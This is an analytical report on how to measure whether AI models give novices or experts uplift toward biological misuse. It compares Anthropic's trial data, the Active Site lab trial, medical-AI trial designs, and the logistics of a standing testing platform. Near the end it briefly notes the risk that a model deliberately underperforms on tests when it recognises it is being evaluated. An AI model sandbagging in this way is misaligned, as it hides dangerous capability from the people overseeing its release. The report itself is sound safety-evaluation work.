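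The May trial tested novices, because the question was whether Claude could help someone with a basic scientific education. The trials in the November card tested people with PhD-level expertise, because the question was now whether it could help a weaker state weapons programme match a stronger one. The table shows both sets, with a dash for any figure that Anthropic does not give in the text of the two cards.

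| Participants and task | Model | People per group | Time allowed | Model users' average score | Control group's average score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, written plan | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (earlier round) | – | – | – | – | 1.53 |
| Novices, written plan | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8–10 | up to 2 days | 0.42 | 0.25 | 1.70 |
| Novices, written plan | Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 | up to 2 days | 0.63 | 0.25 | 2.53 |
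| Experts, written protocol | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | – | 0.403 | about 0.31 | 1.32 |
| Experts, written protocol | Claude Opus 4 | – | 2 days | 0.498 | about 0.27 | 1.82 |
| Experts, written protocol | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 4 days | 0.668 | about 0.34 | 1.97 |

The control scores in the three expert rows are each model's average score divided by its reported ratio.

### The novice trial

In the May trial, the control group had basic internet access, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The outside companies SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed scoring guide. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical mistake.

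Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shared one control group, so the trial needed about 27 people instead of about 36. That group had only 8 to 10 people, so one or two poor plans would have changed both models' ratios noticeably.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and released the model with them as a precaution. The uncertainty in the data supports that decision. The card gives a spread of ±13 percentage points for both the control score and the Opus 4 score, but doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated it. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If they are margins of error,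 the interval is wider.

Deloitte updated its scoring guide after the earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and in the card Anthropic reports that model's ratio under the updated guide. This keeps a change in grading from being mistaken for a change in uplift between model generations, but it doesn't correct for any differences between the two rounds in who took part or how they worked.

The Claude Sonnet 4 group used an early snapshot, which Anthropic thinks was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic did not expect this to change its conclusion. Developers that test before release will often face this problem because the model is still changing while participants work. The reported uplift is then likely to be lower than the released model's, so a platform that tested unreleased models would need to rerun at least the cheaper automated tests on the final version.

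### When the time limit changed

The expert trials show what can go wrong when conditions change between models. Experts had two days to work with Claude Opus 4, while those working with Claude Opus 4.5 had four, as did their control group. The later control group scored higher than the earlier one, so Anthropic compared each model with the control group from its own trial. The control scores in the table differ for all three models, which suggests that Claude Sonnet 3.7 also had its own control group.

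Using a new control group affected the result. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal of increasing capability. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97 against its own control group. The ratio would have been about 2.4 if Anthropic had reused the control group from the Opus 4 trial, and about 2.2 if it had pooled equal numbers from both groups. These ratios would have been higher because the new participants had two more days than those in the Opus 4 trial.

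Separate control groups solve the problem for each model's own ratio, but not for comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.5's users scored 0.17 higher than Claude Opus 4's users, but the control group's score also rose by about 0.065 between the two trials. If the extra time added the same amount to everyone's score, it accounts for nearly 40% of the 0.17 gain. If it multiplied everyone's score by the same factor, about 1.24 based on the control groups, it accounts for about 70%. Chance differences between the two sets of experts add further uncertainty.

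Anthropic says the difference in time may explain some of the gap. Yet in its summary of the card's findings, it says that Claude Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models and cites the higher scores. The size of that improvement depends on the measure. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by about 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference in scores between model users and controls rose by nearly half, from 0.22 to 0.33. A higher control score leaves less room for the ratio to grow, so a limit stated as a ratio becomes harder to reach when participants have more time.

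The experts' critical mistakes are just as hard to compare. They averaged 9.57 out of a possible 18 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 8.36 with Claude Opus 4 and 5.8 with Claude Opus 4.5, against a warning limit of 4.5. The extra two days presumably explain some of the last drop too, but readers cannot tell how much without the control groups' figures. Anthropic notes that even one such mistake would probably ruin the protocol in practice, and that a written protocol may be a poor guide to laboratory success. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the company's next danger threshold, but found this conclusion less clear than it would have liked.

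### How close each comes to a platform

The two projects have different strengths. CESAR's features are those in its plans, and the team may not use all of them.

| Feature of a platform trial | CESAR | Anthropic's 2025 trials |
|---|---|---|
| One protocol for every arm | Yes | No, the time limit changed, and so did the task and the type of participant |
| Control group works under the same conditions as the AI users | Yes | Yes |
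| Several arms share a control group | Yes | Once, for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 |
| Random assignment | Yes | Not stated |
| Older arm stays open when a new one enters | Possible | No |
| Rules for closing an arm early | Yes | None stated |
| Limits fixed before the results | Yes | Yes |
| An outside body chooses what to test | Yes | No |
| No planned end | No | No, each trial is separate |

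The entry on random assignment matters most for how far to trust Anthropic's figures. Anthropic calls the May trial controlled, but does not explain in either card's account of the trials how it assigned people to groups. If participants or staff had any influence over who got Claude, the ratios could reflect differences between the people in each group. Readers could check for this if Anthropic briefly described its method and gave the number of experts in each group.

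Anthropic could have provided the missing overlap by adding a group using Claude Opus 4 to the four-day trial of Claude Opus 4.5. With groups of the size it used in May, that would have taken only about nine more experts. They would have had the same time limit and grading as the Opus 4.5 group, so any difference between the two groups would have come from the models or from chance. Anthropic controls its own old models, so no other company could have withdrawn the snapshot. The overlap would have been worth adding because the company wanted to compare the two models directly.

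Nine people per group would still have been too few to measure the improvement well. If the two corrections above are roughly right, the newer model's real advantage is between 0.05 and 0.11. If scores also vary among experts by about 0.13, as they may have among the novices in May, detecting an advantage of 0.11 with 80% power takes roughly 25 people per group, and detecting 0.05 takes roughly 100. Anthropic's trials can show that a model helps, most clearly when it helps a lot, but they can't reliably rank successive models.

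The company also decides which of its models to test, when, and under which conditions. In the May trial, outside firms recruited the participants and did the grading, which limited the company's influence on the scores, but no outsider could add a rival's model. CESAR's arrangement would avoid this, because a body with no product of its own applies published criteria to entries from 48 applicants. That arrangement would be harder to copy in misuse testing, because companies own the unfiltered models and would have to agree to share them.

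### Who else could build on these designs

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many other developers run repeated trials, because much of this work stays private. Active Site's planned follow-up trial could add a second public series, this one involving physical laboratory work. If the team keeps the five tasks and the scoring from its first trial, it could show how novices with newer models compare with a new control group. To compare the newer models directly with those of mid-2025, it would also need some participants to use the old models, if they are still available.

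CESAR's protocol is public, and Gartlehner and colleagues write that other investigators can adopt the design. They have evidence reviews in mind, but a team studying misuse could reuse, almost unchanged, the reserve list of candidates, the contracts with developers, and Cochrane's practice of assessing each function of a tool separately. Separate assessments would suit uplift research because a model may help greatly with planning an experiment and hardly at all with carrying it out. The team would have to write its own stopping rules, recruit people willing to work without AI, and replace thousands of quick screening decisions with far fewer, slower human attempts.

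## Can data from earlier participants be re-used to assess a new model?

All the designs described so far recruit new people for each new model. Three teams have instead tried to learn about a new model from the records of people who worked with an older one. Two study medical prediction tools, and the third studied the conversations from the Active Site trial.

### Patients flagged by both models

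*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trial design called BRIDGE for AI models that estimate a patient's risk of disease. One such model reads mammograms (breast X-rays) and flags the women most likely to develop cancer. In a trial, a computer randomly assigns each flagged woman to an extra MRI scan or to mammograms alone. The model affects her health only through the decision to offer a scan. If an old model and a new one flag the same woman, she gets the same offer, so her results are evidence about both.

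The new model can also read old mammograms. A team that has completed a trial of the old model can run the new one on the same women and see whom it would have flagged. It re-uses the results of women flagged by both models and recruits new participants only from among those whom the new model alone flags. If c is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flagged, the benefit of acting on the new model's flags is:

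benefit = c × (benefit among patients both flag) + (1 − c) × (benefit among patients only the new model flags)

If the two trials would otherwise be the same size, the new one needs only 1 − c of its usual number of participants.

Nercessian and colleagues measured c on real medical records, using the 5% of patients each model ranked as highest risk. Mirai, a mammogram model, shared 46.6% of its high-risk group with its predecessor, ImgOnly DL. Two versions of a sepsis model shared 64.8%. But Mirai shared only 2.5% with an older model trained to rate breast density instead of cancer risk. Re-use therefore saves the most data collection when successive models predict the same thing.

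The team then calculated the saving for a hypothetical trial of extra MRI scans for women flagged by Mirai. They assumed that 2% of these women would otherwise develop advanced cancer and that the scans would cut that rate by 30%. An ordinary trial would need 20,392 women for 80% power. If a trial of ImgOnly DL had already finished, the team could re-use 9,503 records and recruit only about 10,900 women. This would avoid 1,901 scans, saving about $2.85 million at $1,500 each. If the earlier trial were only half complete, the saving would be half as large.

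### What has to stay the same

Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for deciding whether re-use is valid. The two trials must recruit similar patients, define and measure the outcome the same way, and offer the same treatment after a flag. Clinicians must also follow both models' recommendations equally often.

Changes over time cause less error here than when a team adds early controls to a later comparison. BRIDGE re-uses treated and untreated patients from the same old trial. Random assignment already made those two groups comparable, so changes over time cause an error only if the benefit of treatment has changed. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of more high-risk women taking tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. If this lowers the rate of advanced cancer from 2% to 1.5% and scans still prevent 30% of cases, they now prevent 4.5 cases per 1,000 women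 instead of 6, and the old data overstate the benefit by a third.

Reusing data also carries over chance errors from the old trial. Nearly half of the evidence about Mirai would come from the ImgOnly DL trial, so a chance imbalance in that trial would affect the results for both models, as an unrepresentative shared control group would. If developers mostly build successors to models whose trials went well, these errors will usually favor the new model.

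### Bounds for a model that was never in a trial

BRIDGE assumes that clinicians respond to a flag in the same way whichever model raised it. They may not, because people learn to ignore a system that often raises false alarms. The method in *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) allows for this and needs no new participants. It uses data from a completed trial that randomly assigned hospitals to different alert systems or to none, and calculates a range for how patients would do under a new system.

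The method depends on four assumptions:

- A model affects patients only through its output and through how well it performs, which a single number such as accuracy can capture.
- The same output from a better-performing model never leads to a worse result.
- A neutral output, such as no alert, leaves care as it would be without any model.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

For each type of patient, the analysts then look for a tested model that gave the output the new model would give. If the new model would raise no alert, results from the hospitals without a system show what would happen. If a less accurate model raised the same alert, its patients' results set a lower limit, because under the second assumption the new model's results can't be worse. A more accurate model's results set an upper limit. If no tested model ever alerted for such patients, the limits are the worst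 and best possible outcomes. Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can narrow this range without further assumptions.

Chen and Oberst simulate four equally common groups of patients, numbered from highest to lowest risk. One tested model alerts doctors to group 2 and another to groups 3 and 4. Alerts do little for group 1, presumably because doctors are already watching those patients. The simulated trial included neither of the models in the table. The table's figures follow from the probabilities they give, and the ranges leave out chance error.

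| New model | Alerts for | Accuracy | True survival | Range calculated from the old trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Groups 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71% | 70–83% |
| Second | Groups 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48% | 36–63% |

The second model predicts disease more accurately, but far more patients survive with the first. Since the two ranges do not overlap, a hospital could choose correctly between the models without testing either one. Chen and Oberst therefore warn against adopting an update just because it is more accurate. They also advise including several models with different outputs in the original trial. This makes the trial more likely to cover a later model's outputs and lets researchers partly check the assumptions. For example, where two tested models gave the same output, patients should do at least as well with the better one.

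The method suits hospitals better than misuse teams, because hospitals mostly need a lower limit on how much good a new model would do, while misuse teams need an upper limit on its effect. If the new model outperforms every model in the old trial, the upper limit for anyone who gets advice is the best possible outcome. This is true even if the new model's advice is identical to an older one's, because people might trust the better model more and succeed more often. New flagship models usually outperform older ones, so the method could hardly ever rule out dangerous uplift.

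### Rereading the Active Site conversations

The Active Site trial found no clear uplift on its central laboratory tasks, and commentators disagreed about why. Some said novices lacked the hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply, while others said the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. To investigate, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), a team from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, used the trial's data, participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what participants had done. They report this work in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

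The team concentrated on a task whose first step participants could do at a computer. Participants had to pick the right materials from a supplied list and choose a method for combining them. The team expected a model to get this right if the user gave it enough information.

The original trial judged participants' choice of materials by what they requested. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the right ones. Only 12 people succeeded, so the obstacle seemed to be the lab work. But many people had requested several materials, some of them wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reassessed the choice by what each person used in their last attempt.

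| Stage reached | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 |

On this count, more than half of the people who requested materials went wrong before their hands-on skill mattered. The success rate at the bench rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). With so few people, the 95% interval for the second figure is about 26% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate could be "as high as" 41% and that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, in which case the rest would have done worse at the bench even with perfect advice.

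The reanalysis also found that the 2026 models avoid several serious errors in the advice from mid-2025 and cope much better with badly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find more uplift. That is a reasonable prediction, but the counts come from the AI arm alone, so they do not measure uplift even for the old models.

### Replaying old questions

A team could assess any new model by giving it the questions that earlier participants typed and grading its answers. This replay needs no new participants, and the questions are as vague and incomplete as those real novices ask.

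But BRIDGE works because a mammogram is the same whichever model reads it, whereas a participant's second question depends on the model's first answer. Suppose a participant asked which material to use, the old model named the wrong one, and the participant then asked how to prepare it. If the new model had named the right one, the participant would not have asked that second question. Replay therefore compares the two models fairly only up to the first point where the new model's answer would have changed what the participant did next. Beyond that point, a team can test whether the new model detects the mistake in the old conversation, which is useful but is a different test. The team could also use another AI system to simulate the novice, but it would need evidence that the system makes the mistakes a novice would.

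BRIDGE's way of saving participants fails for the same reason. It relies on running both risk models on a woman's mammogram before deciding whether to recruit her, but a team cannot know in advance which novices would get the same advice from two chatbots, because the novices have not asked anything yet.

A new model's better answers may not help the person reading them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on written biology problems with and without AI. On one test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions about virology, the Hindustan Times reported that experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models working alone 55% to 61%. Those models may be newer than the ones the novices used, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, novices seem to miss much of the help a model could give, either because they ask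 the wrong question or because they don't recognise the right answer. A gain measured by replay could shrink in the same way when novices have to use the answers.

Replay can also exaggerate progress if a team selects the questions badly. Suppose the old model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If the team replays only the questions the model got wrong, the same model will seem to have improved from 0% to about 60%. The team can avoid this error by replaying a random sample of all the questions or, if the developer has kept the old snapshot available, by running the old model again alongside the new one.

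### Testing a prediction with a small new arm

A team can use a replay to make a prediction, then test it on a small number of people. In the Active Site trial, 29 of the 77 people in the AI arm (38%) made a workable choice of materials and method. Suppose a new model answers the replayed questions so much better that the team predicts 85%. The team writes this prediction down and then asks 40 new participants to make the same choice with the new model's help. This test needs no laboratory and could take hours instead of weeks.

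If 34 of the 40 choose well, the 95% interval is about 71% to 93%, which fits the prediction. If only 18 do, the interval is about 31% to 60%, so the prediction is wrong and better advice did not lead to better choices. The 2025 figure of 38% comes from other people at another time, so the team also needs concurrent controls to measure uplift on this step. Adding a second group of 40 with only internet access would bring the total to 80 people, compared with 640 for a full two-arm trial that could detect a doubling of Active Site's 6.6% control rate.

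The small arm tests only some of the steps between getting good advice and finishing the work. If 85% of people make a workable choice and 41% of those succeed at the bench, about 35% of everyone should complete the task, up from 16% in 2025. But the extra people who now choose well are those the old models failed to help, and they may be less able in the laboratory. If only 20% of them succeed, the overall rate is about 25%. Finding out which figure is right would take a larger arm that did the laboratory work, because even 14 successes among 40 people (35%) would give an interval from about 22% to 50%.

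If the small arms agreed with replay's predictions for three or four models in a row, a team could rely on replay for minor updates. The errors to watch for are predictions that are too low, because they would lead the team to skip a full test of a model that needs one.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Benchmarks offer a faster prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that uses older models with known uplift to estimate how much each benchmark score contributes:

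predicted uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Each β is the change in uplift associated with scoring one point higher on that benchmark. A developer could use a new model's scores to predict its uplift without recruiting anyone. Vaccaro and colleagues intend this for minor versions, and would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

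Benchmark results arrive quickly. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It found that the model was still highly capable in biology, with some scores higher and others lower than those of earlier models. From these scores, a regression would probably have predicted little change in uplift.

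The β values are hard to estimate because each model tested in a human trial adds only one data point. An equation with three benchmarks and a constant has four unknowns, so it would fit any four models perfectly, and the fit would not be evidence that the equation is right. Even with one benchmark, the prediction is very uncertain. Suppose one trial finds an uplift of −1 point and another finds 5 points for a model that scores 10 points higher on the benchmark, each with a standard error of 4 points. A straight line through these results predicts an uplift of 11 points for a model that scores 10 points higher still. The standard error of that prediction is about 9 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 29, even if the relationship really is a straight line. A new flagship model will often score higher than every model in the data, so the team would usually have to extend the line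 in this way.

Scores also measure the model, not its user. In a 2026 post for METR, a co-author of the Active Site trial notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models that gave novices no clear benefit in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to forecast the trial's results, and their forecasts of success were also too high.

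Vaccaro and colleagues also mention the risk that a model may deliberately underperform on tests, concealing what it can do. Replay could have the same problem if the model can tell that it is being tested, though questions typed by real novices may be harder to recognise as a test than a published benchmark.

Replay makes a more useful prediction than a regression on benchmark scores, because its prediction is about a particular step, which a small arm can check. The regression predicts uplift on the whole task, and checking that takes a full trial. Unlike the regression, though, replay needs transcripts from an earlier trial of the same task, and these transcripts become less representative as people get better at asking questions.

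Neither prediction is strong enough to clear a model for release, but either could add to the benchmark screen used to decide which models get an arm. The spot checks should then include some models expected to give little uplift, since an underestimate would leave a dangerous model below the limit.

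## How quickly could a platform report on a new model, and what would it need to run?

A standing platform could report on a new AI model in about five weeks if participants did a two-day written task, or about 22 weeks if they did an eight-week laboratory task. The leading model changes about every seven weeks, so only results from the written task would usually arrive while the model was still among the newest.

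### Where the time goes

A platform saves the most time on set-up. Once a team has a laboratory, a protocol, trained staff and ethics approval, adding a model takes an appendix to the protocol and a snapshot of the model. *Economic Evaluation of Cost and Time Required for a Platform Trial* (Park, Sharif and colleagues, 2022) reports how long experts on drug platforms think each step takes. Their average estimate for adding a treatment was three months, and their other answers imply that setting up a new two-group trial takes nearly eight. AI models need no pharmacy or drug supply, so adding one may take only a few weeks, unless negotiations with the developer are slow.

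The speed of recruitment depends on how many people can work in the laboratory at once. The number there at any time equals the number who start each week multiplied by the weeks each one stays. A platform recruits continuously, but it has to divide each week's new participants among the new model's arm and all the arms already open.

The platform can shorten grading and analysis, which took longer than anything else in the Active Site trial, but not the task itself. Hong and colleagues published 26 weeks after the last session, although their staff graded samples in batches and DNA sequencing results came back within a day. Most of that time presumably went to analysis, writing and review by an advisory board that had to authorise publication. A platform could write its analysis code and report template once, and publish each model's main result before the details. RECOVERY announced its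 preliminary dexamethasone result eight days after closing the arm.

### Two worked examples

Suppose that 64 people start every Monday. For the laboratory task, each model needs 320 users and 320 concurrent controls, enough to detect a doubling of Active Site's 6.6% control rate. The written task needs 96 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 if scores vary as much as they may have among Anthropic's novices. Model A enters on 4 January 2027, and the computer divides each week's intake equally between A and the control group. Model B enters eight weeks later. The three groups share the 64 places for three weeks, until A reaches 320 users and closes. B and the control group then continue.

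| | Eight-week laboratory task | Two-day written task |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 320 | 96 |
| Weekly intakes needed | 11 | 3 |
| Grading and analysis (assumed) | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Result for model A (enters 4 January) | 4 June | 5 February |
| Result for model B (enters 1 March) | 30 July | 2 April |
| Time from entry to result | 22 weeks | 5 weeks |

By the time the laboratory result for model A came out, the leading model would typically have changed three times. Recruiting faster would shorten the wait, but even if all 640 people started on the first day and the analysis took one week, the result would still take nine weeks.

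Recruiting faster also requires more space. If 64 people started each week and stayed for eight weeks, 512 would be working at any time. Active Site had 153, split between morning and afternoon sessions. A laboratory of that size could start only about 19 people a week, and the result for model A would take about 45 weeks even if no other model joined. The 512-person platform would also pay for about 9,500 hours of participants' time a week. At $20 an hour, wages for the 1,216 people in the laboratory example would come to about $3.6 million.

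The written task needs expert graders but no lab benches. If two experts each spent an hour on every plan, the 192 plans for one model would take 384 hours to grade, or about two weeks for five full-time graders. Model A's arm would have closed five weeks before Model B's opened, so the two models would share no controls, and the platform would save set-up time but would not need fewer participants.

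The faster result is also less realistic, as the gap between test scores and laboratory results at Active Site suggests. A shorter laboratory task might be a compromise. In the Active Site trial, people with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average than controls, and with fewer attempts, so some of the effect may show up early. If a team could design a two-week laboratory task that about half of novices complete, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect a gain like the one on the cell-growing task. Only 128 people would be in the laboratory at once, and the result would take about ten weeks. No one has shown that success on such a task predicts success over eight weeks.

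### What medical platforms cost to set up

Park and colleagues emailed 146 experts and got answers from 16, 11 of whom worked in the private sector. They used the answers to simulate trials modelled on STAMPEDE, a British prostate cancer platform that has tested ten treatments since 2005.

| | Ordinary two-group trial | Platform trial |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the protocol | 3.9 months | 8.8 months |
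| Getting approvals | 3.7 months | 6.5 months |
| Building the database | 2.8 months | 5.4 months |
| Total set-up time (some steps overlap) | 0.65 years | 1.31 years |
| Total set-up cost | $1.09 million | $2.24 million |
| Adding a treatment later | needs a new trial | 3 months, about $76,000 |

Counting only set-up costs, a platform that starts with one treatment becomes cheaper than separate trials at the third treatment. Park and colleagues assumed 120 hospitals for the platform and 50 for the two-group trial, at $9,440 each to set up. The additional hospitals account for more than half of the platform's extra set-up cost. An uplift platform could run in one laboratory, so it might become cheaper sooner.

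Savings on the whole programme were smaller than the set-up figures suggest. Ten separate two-group trials cost 57.5% more than the platform, which cost about $105 million. A six-group trial followed by five two-group trials cost 17.4% more than the platform. The five treatments that joined later are closer to how AI models arrive, and testing them in separate trials cost only 12.6% more.

Park and colleagues also report that separate trials took over four times as long in total. That total adds up the durations of trials that ran side by side, so it does not mean a platform would deliver results four times sooner.

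### The case against building the platform first

In *Logistical Challenges in Platform Randomized Trials* (*Clinical Epidemiology*, 2026), Thorlund, Park and colleagues question whether these savings hold in practice, because the simulations assume steady recruitment, well-prepared hospitals and little idle time between arms. A real platform has to pay for coordinators, a safety board and computer systems even when few arms are recruiting. More than 59 platform trials registered during the Covid-19 pandemic, but only a handful ever added a treatment. A platform that closes early can cost more than the separate trials it was meant to replace.

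They also misstate the savings they question, citing Park and colleagues' result as a reduction of 17–57%. Those percentages are how much more the separate trials cost, and the actual savings are about 15% and 37%. Their own cost comparison is an illustration based on published estimates and experience, so it does not show how often platforms lose money.

Thorlund and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary trial whose data systems and governance leave room for more arms, and expanding it only if it runs well. Their example is a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest, which randomised 1,900 adults and led to a platform that has since enrolled more than 3,000. They think building the platform first can work in exceptional cases, where funding is secure and hospitals are used to running trials together. One success is weak evidence for starting with an ordinary trial, but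 the advice suits uplift research because nobody yet knows whether developers would keep supplying models.

The people who run platforms describe similar difficulties. *Barriers and Facilitators of Platform Trials* (McLennan, Griessbach and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 40 people involved in 36 platforms, none of them funded by industry. Of those who answered each question, 89% said that planning took longer than for an ordinary trial, and 82% said that it needed more expertise and training. Just over half found adding an arm quicker to plan than a new trial, but 22% found it slower. Respondents disagreed on whether platforms cost more overall.

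Several problems came from the lack of an end date. One respondent could not get insurance without making up an end date. Hospitals staffed the platform as a single trial although it had the workload of several. Another respondent described nurses who were exhausted and glad when it stopped. An uplift platform would probably have the same staffing problem, since new models arrive faster than new drugs.

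Advocates claim larger gains. Slides in the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's *Advancing Real-Time Adaptive Platform Trials* (2025) include claims by Protas, a non-profit founded by one of RECOVERY's leaders, of 40% faster start-up, 25% lower site costs and 75% lower monitoring costs. The slides give no data behind these figures, which concern Protas's software and its way of running trials in general. At the same meeting, a Berry Consultants statistician listed the amount of work needed before the trial opens as the first challenge. A speaker from Lindus Health, a company that runs trials, said that statisticians often see real data late and in unfamiliar formats, which he called fatal for adaptive trials.

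A new platform could avoid some of the preparation by adapting existing documents. *Developing generic templates to shape the future* (Gidh-Jain, Parke and colleagues, 2024) describes free templates for a master protocol, a treatment appendix, an analysis plan and the rules of a monitoring committee. The templates come from EU-PEARL, a European project in which 36 partners spent three and a half years on platform methods. An uplift team would have to rewrite the parts about drugs but could keep the division between master protocol and appendix.

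Governance could be simpler than in medicine. Wilcox and colleagues describe a central committee with separate groups for treatments, ethics, data and follow-up, and recommend one budget for the platform and a separate one for each part. A single laboratory testing one kind of product might need only a steering committee, an independent monitoring committee and a small data team.

### Access to models and fixed versions

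The platform would need each new model before its release, with the safeguards removed. Some developers have given partial access of this kind. Three let Active Site's participants use their models with the safety classifiers off, but those models were already on the market. SecureBio got GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release, which would be enough time to recruit for the written trial but not to grade it. To publish on release day, the platform would need the model about five weeks early for a written result and about five months early for a laboratory result, and few developers would accept five months.

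Giving an unreleased, unfiltered model to hundreds of novices is also risky. Active Site let participants use the models only on study devices and during study hours, which is a starting point for precautions.

In the laboratory example, each snapshot would have to stay available for 18 weeks, which ordinary access does not guarantee. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) took its measurements in May and June, then checked in August 2026 whether fifteen models it named were still available. Ten had become unavailable, all of them less than seven weeks after the measurements began.

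A model can change while keeping its name. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), performance on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Changes in hardware or software can also alter a fixed model's behaviour. Developers offer dated versions but can retire them, so the platform would need a contract that covers the version, its settings and the dates. Paskov and colleagues report such guarantees as a proposal, not an existing practice.

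### People and tasks

Participants are no longer novices after eight weeks of laboratory work, so each can take part only once. Active Site recruited from the Boston area through universities, social media and community events, and fell slightly short of its target of 160. Nobody maintains a standing pool of biology novices. A platform that started 64 novices a week would need more than 3,300 a year, and would probably have to open in several cities. Recruiting for written tasks is easier because participants can work from anywhere and commercial firms already supply them.

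Tasks also leak, because participants talk to friends, and later participants, and possibly later models, can learn the tasks from published papers. Hong and colleagues' paper, for example, gives the pass mark for every task. The platform would therefore need replacements of equal difficulty, which are hard to write. Active Site's team ran pilot simulations and still had to relax one requirement on the second day. After the trial, but before anyone knew which arm the results belonged to, the team also cut another task's pass mark to a fifth of its original level, to match what its own staff could achieve with the materials supplied.

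With the variation assumed for the written task, showing that the old and new versions are equally hard, meaning that their average scores differ by less than 0.05, takes about 115 people on each. This must be shown separately for people with and without a model, since a new task may happen to suit chatbots, so the full check takes about 460 people.

A cheaper method is to use several versions of a task at once, assign each participant one at random, and replace one version at a time. People using a model and their concurrent controls would face the same mixture, so a harder replacement would not favour either group. The versions that stay in use would link one period to the next, as overlapping arms do. If the gap between the model's users and the controls widened only on the oldest version, the team would suspect that this version had leaked into the model's training data. The people Paskov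 and colleagues interviewed want shared task libraries, which would spread the cost of writing versions, but the field has no common experimental platform on which to use them.

### Results, ethics and money

A finding that a model gives dangerous uplift is useful to both governments and attackers. Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing. Interviewees suggested publishing the main findings and restricting sensitive details to approved readers. Both arrangements exist for individual studies, but a platform would also need to protect interim results. An independent monitoring committee could hold them, with rules set in advance for when to warn the developer or a government.

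Ethical review is the requirement closest to being met. A commercial ethics board approved Active Site's protocol and every amendment, and a biosafety committee was also involved. A platform would need approval for each new model, and some regulators in McLennan and colleagues' survey treated a new arm as a new trial. A larger concern is that a platform would teach laboratory skills to 3,300 people a year, compared with 153 in Active Site's study. Active Site limited this risk by keeping the tasks biologically unrelated, so that nobody carried out a real project from start to finish, and this precaution would matter more at the platform's scale.

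Active Site, a non-profit, is the nearest thing to an independent operator, but it was not fully independent of developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, was one of its three funders. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, another funder, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design, though staff from six technology companies helped with design and operations. Some of that help is unavoidable, because only developers can switch off their models' filters.

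Paskov and colleagues think public bodies and charities are best placed to pay for shared infrastructure and studies of several companies' models. But most grants pay for a single project. McLennan and colleagues' respondents described piecing together several grants, and one funder would pay only for arms that opened together. Sums of the right size exist. CGD reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to large randomised trials, but these are trials of economic programmes, and the money comes from a developer.

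Wilcox and colleagues describe a hybrid arrangement in which one sponsor runs the core of a platform and others support its parts. In an uplift platform, a public funder could pay for the laboratory and staff. Developers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund before an outside committee chose the models, so a developer could not save money or influence the choice by withdrawing one. No uplift study works this way yet.

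### A fixed calendar of small trials

A team could avoid most of these demands by running a small written trial every three months. The team would announce each date a year ahead and split 384 people into four equal groups to do a two-day task. Two groups would use the strongest new models, one would use the best model from the previous round, and one would work without AI. All four would work in the same week, so the team would not have to adjust for changes over time. Including the older model would let the team measure directly how much the new ones add.

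Fixing the date lets the team recruit participants and book graders before it knows which models it will test. Developers would know when to provide a snapshot and would need to keep it available for a week instead of months. Costs would also be far lower, because four rounds a year at 16 hours per person come to about 24,600 paid hours, a twentieth of what the laboratory platform would use.

The main drawback of testing in rounds is the wait. A model released at a random moment would wait six and a half weeks on average for the next round, and testing and grading would take about three more. The result would arrive after nine or ten weeks, later than from a standing written trial but much earlier than from the laboratory. A developer could also postpone a model's test by releasing it just after a round, unless the developer had agreed to provide models early.

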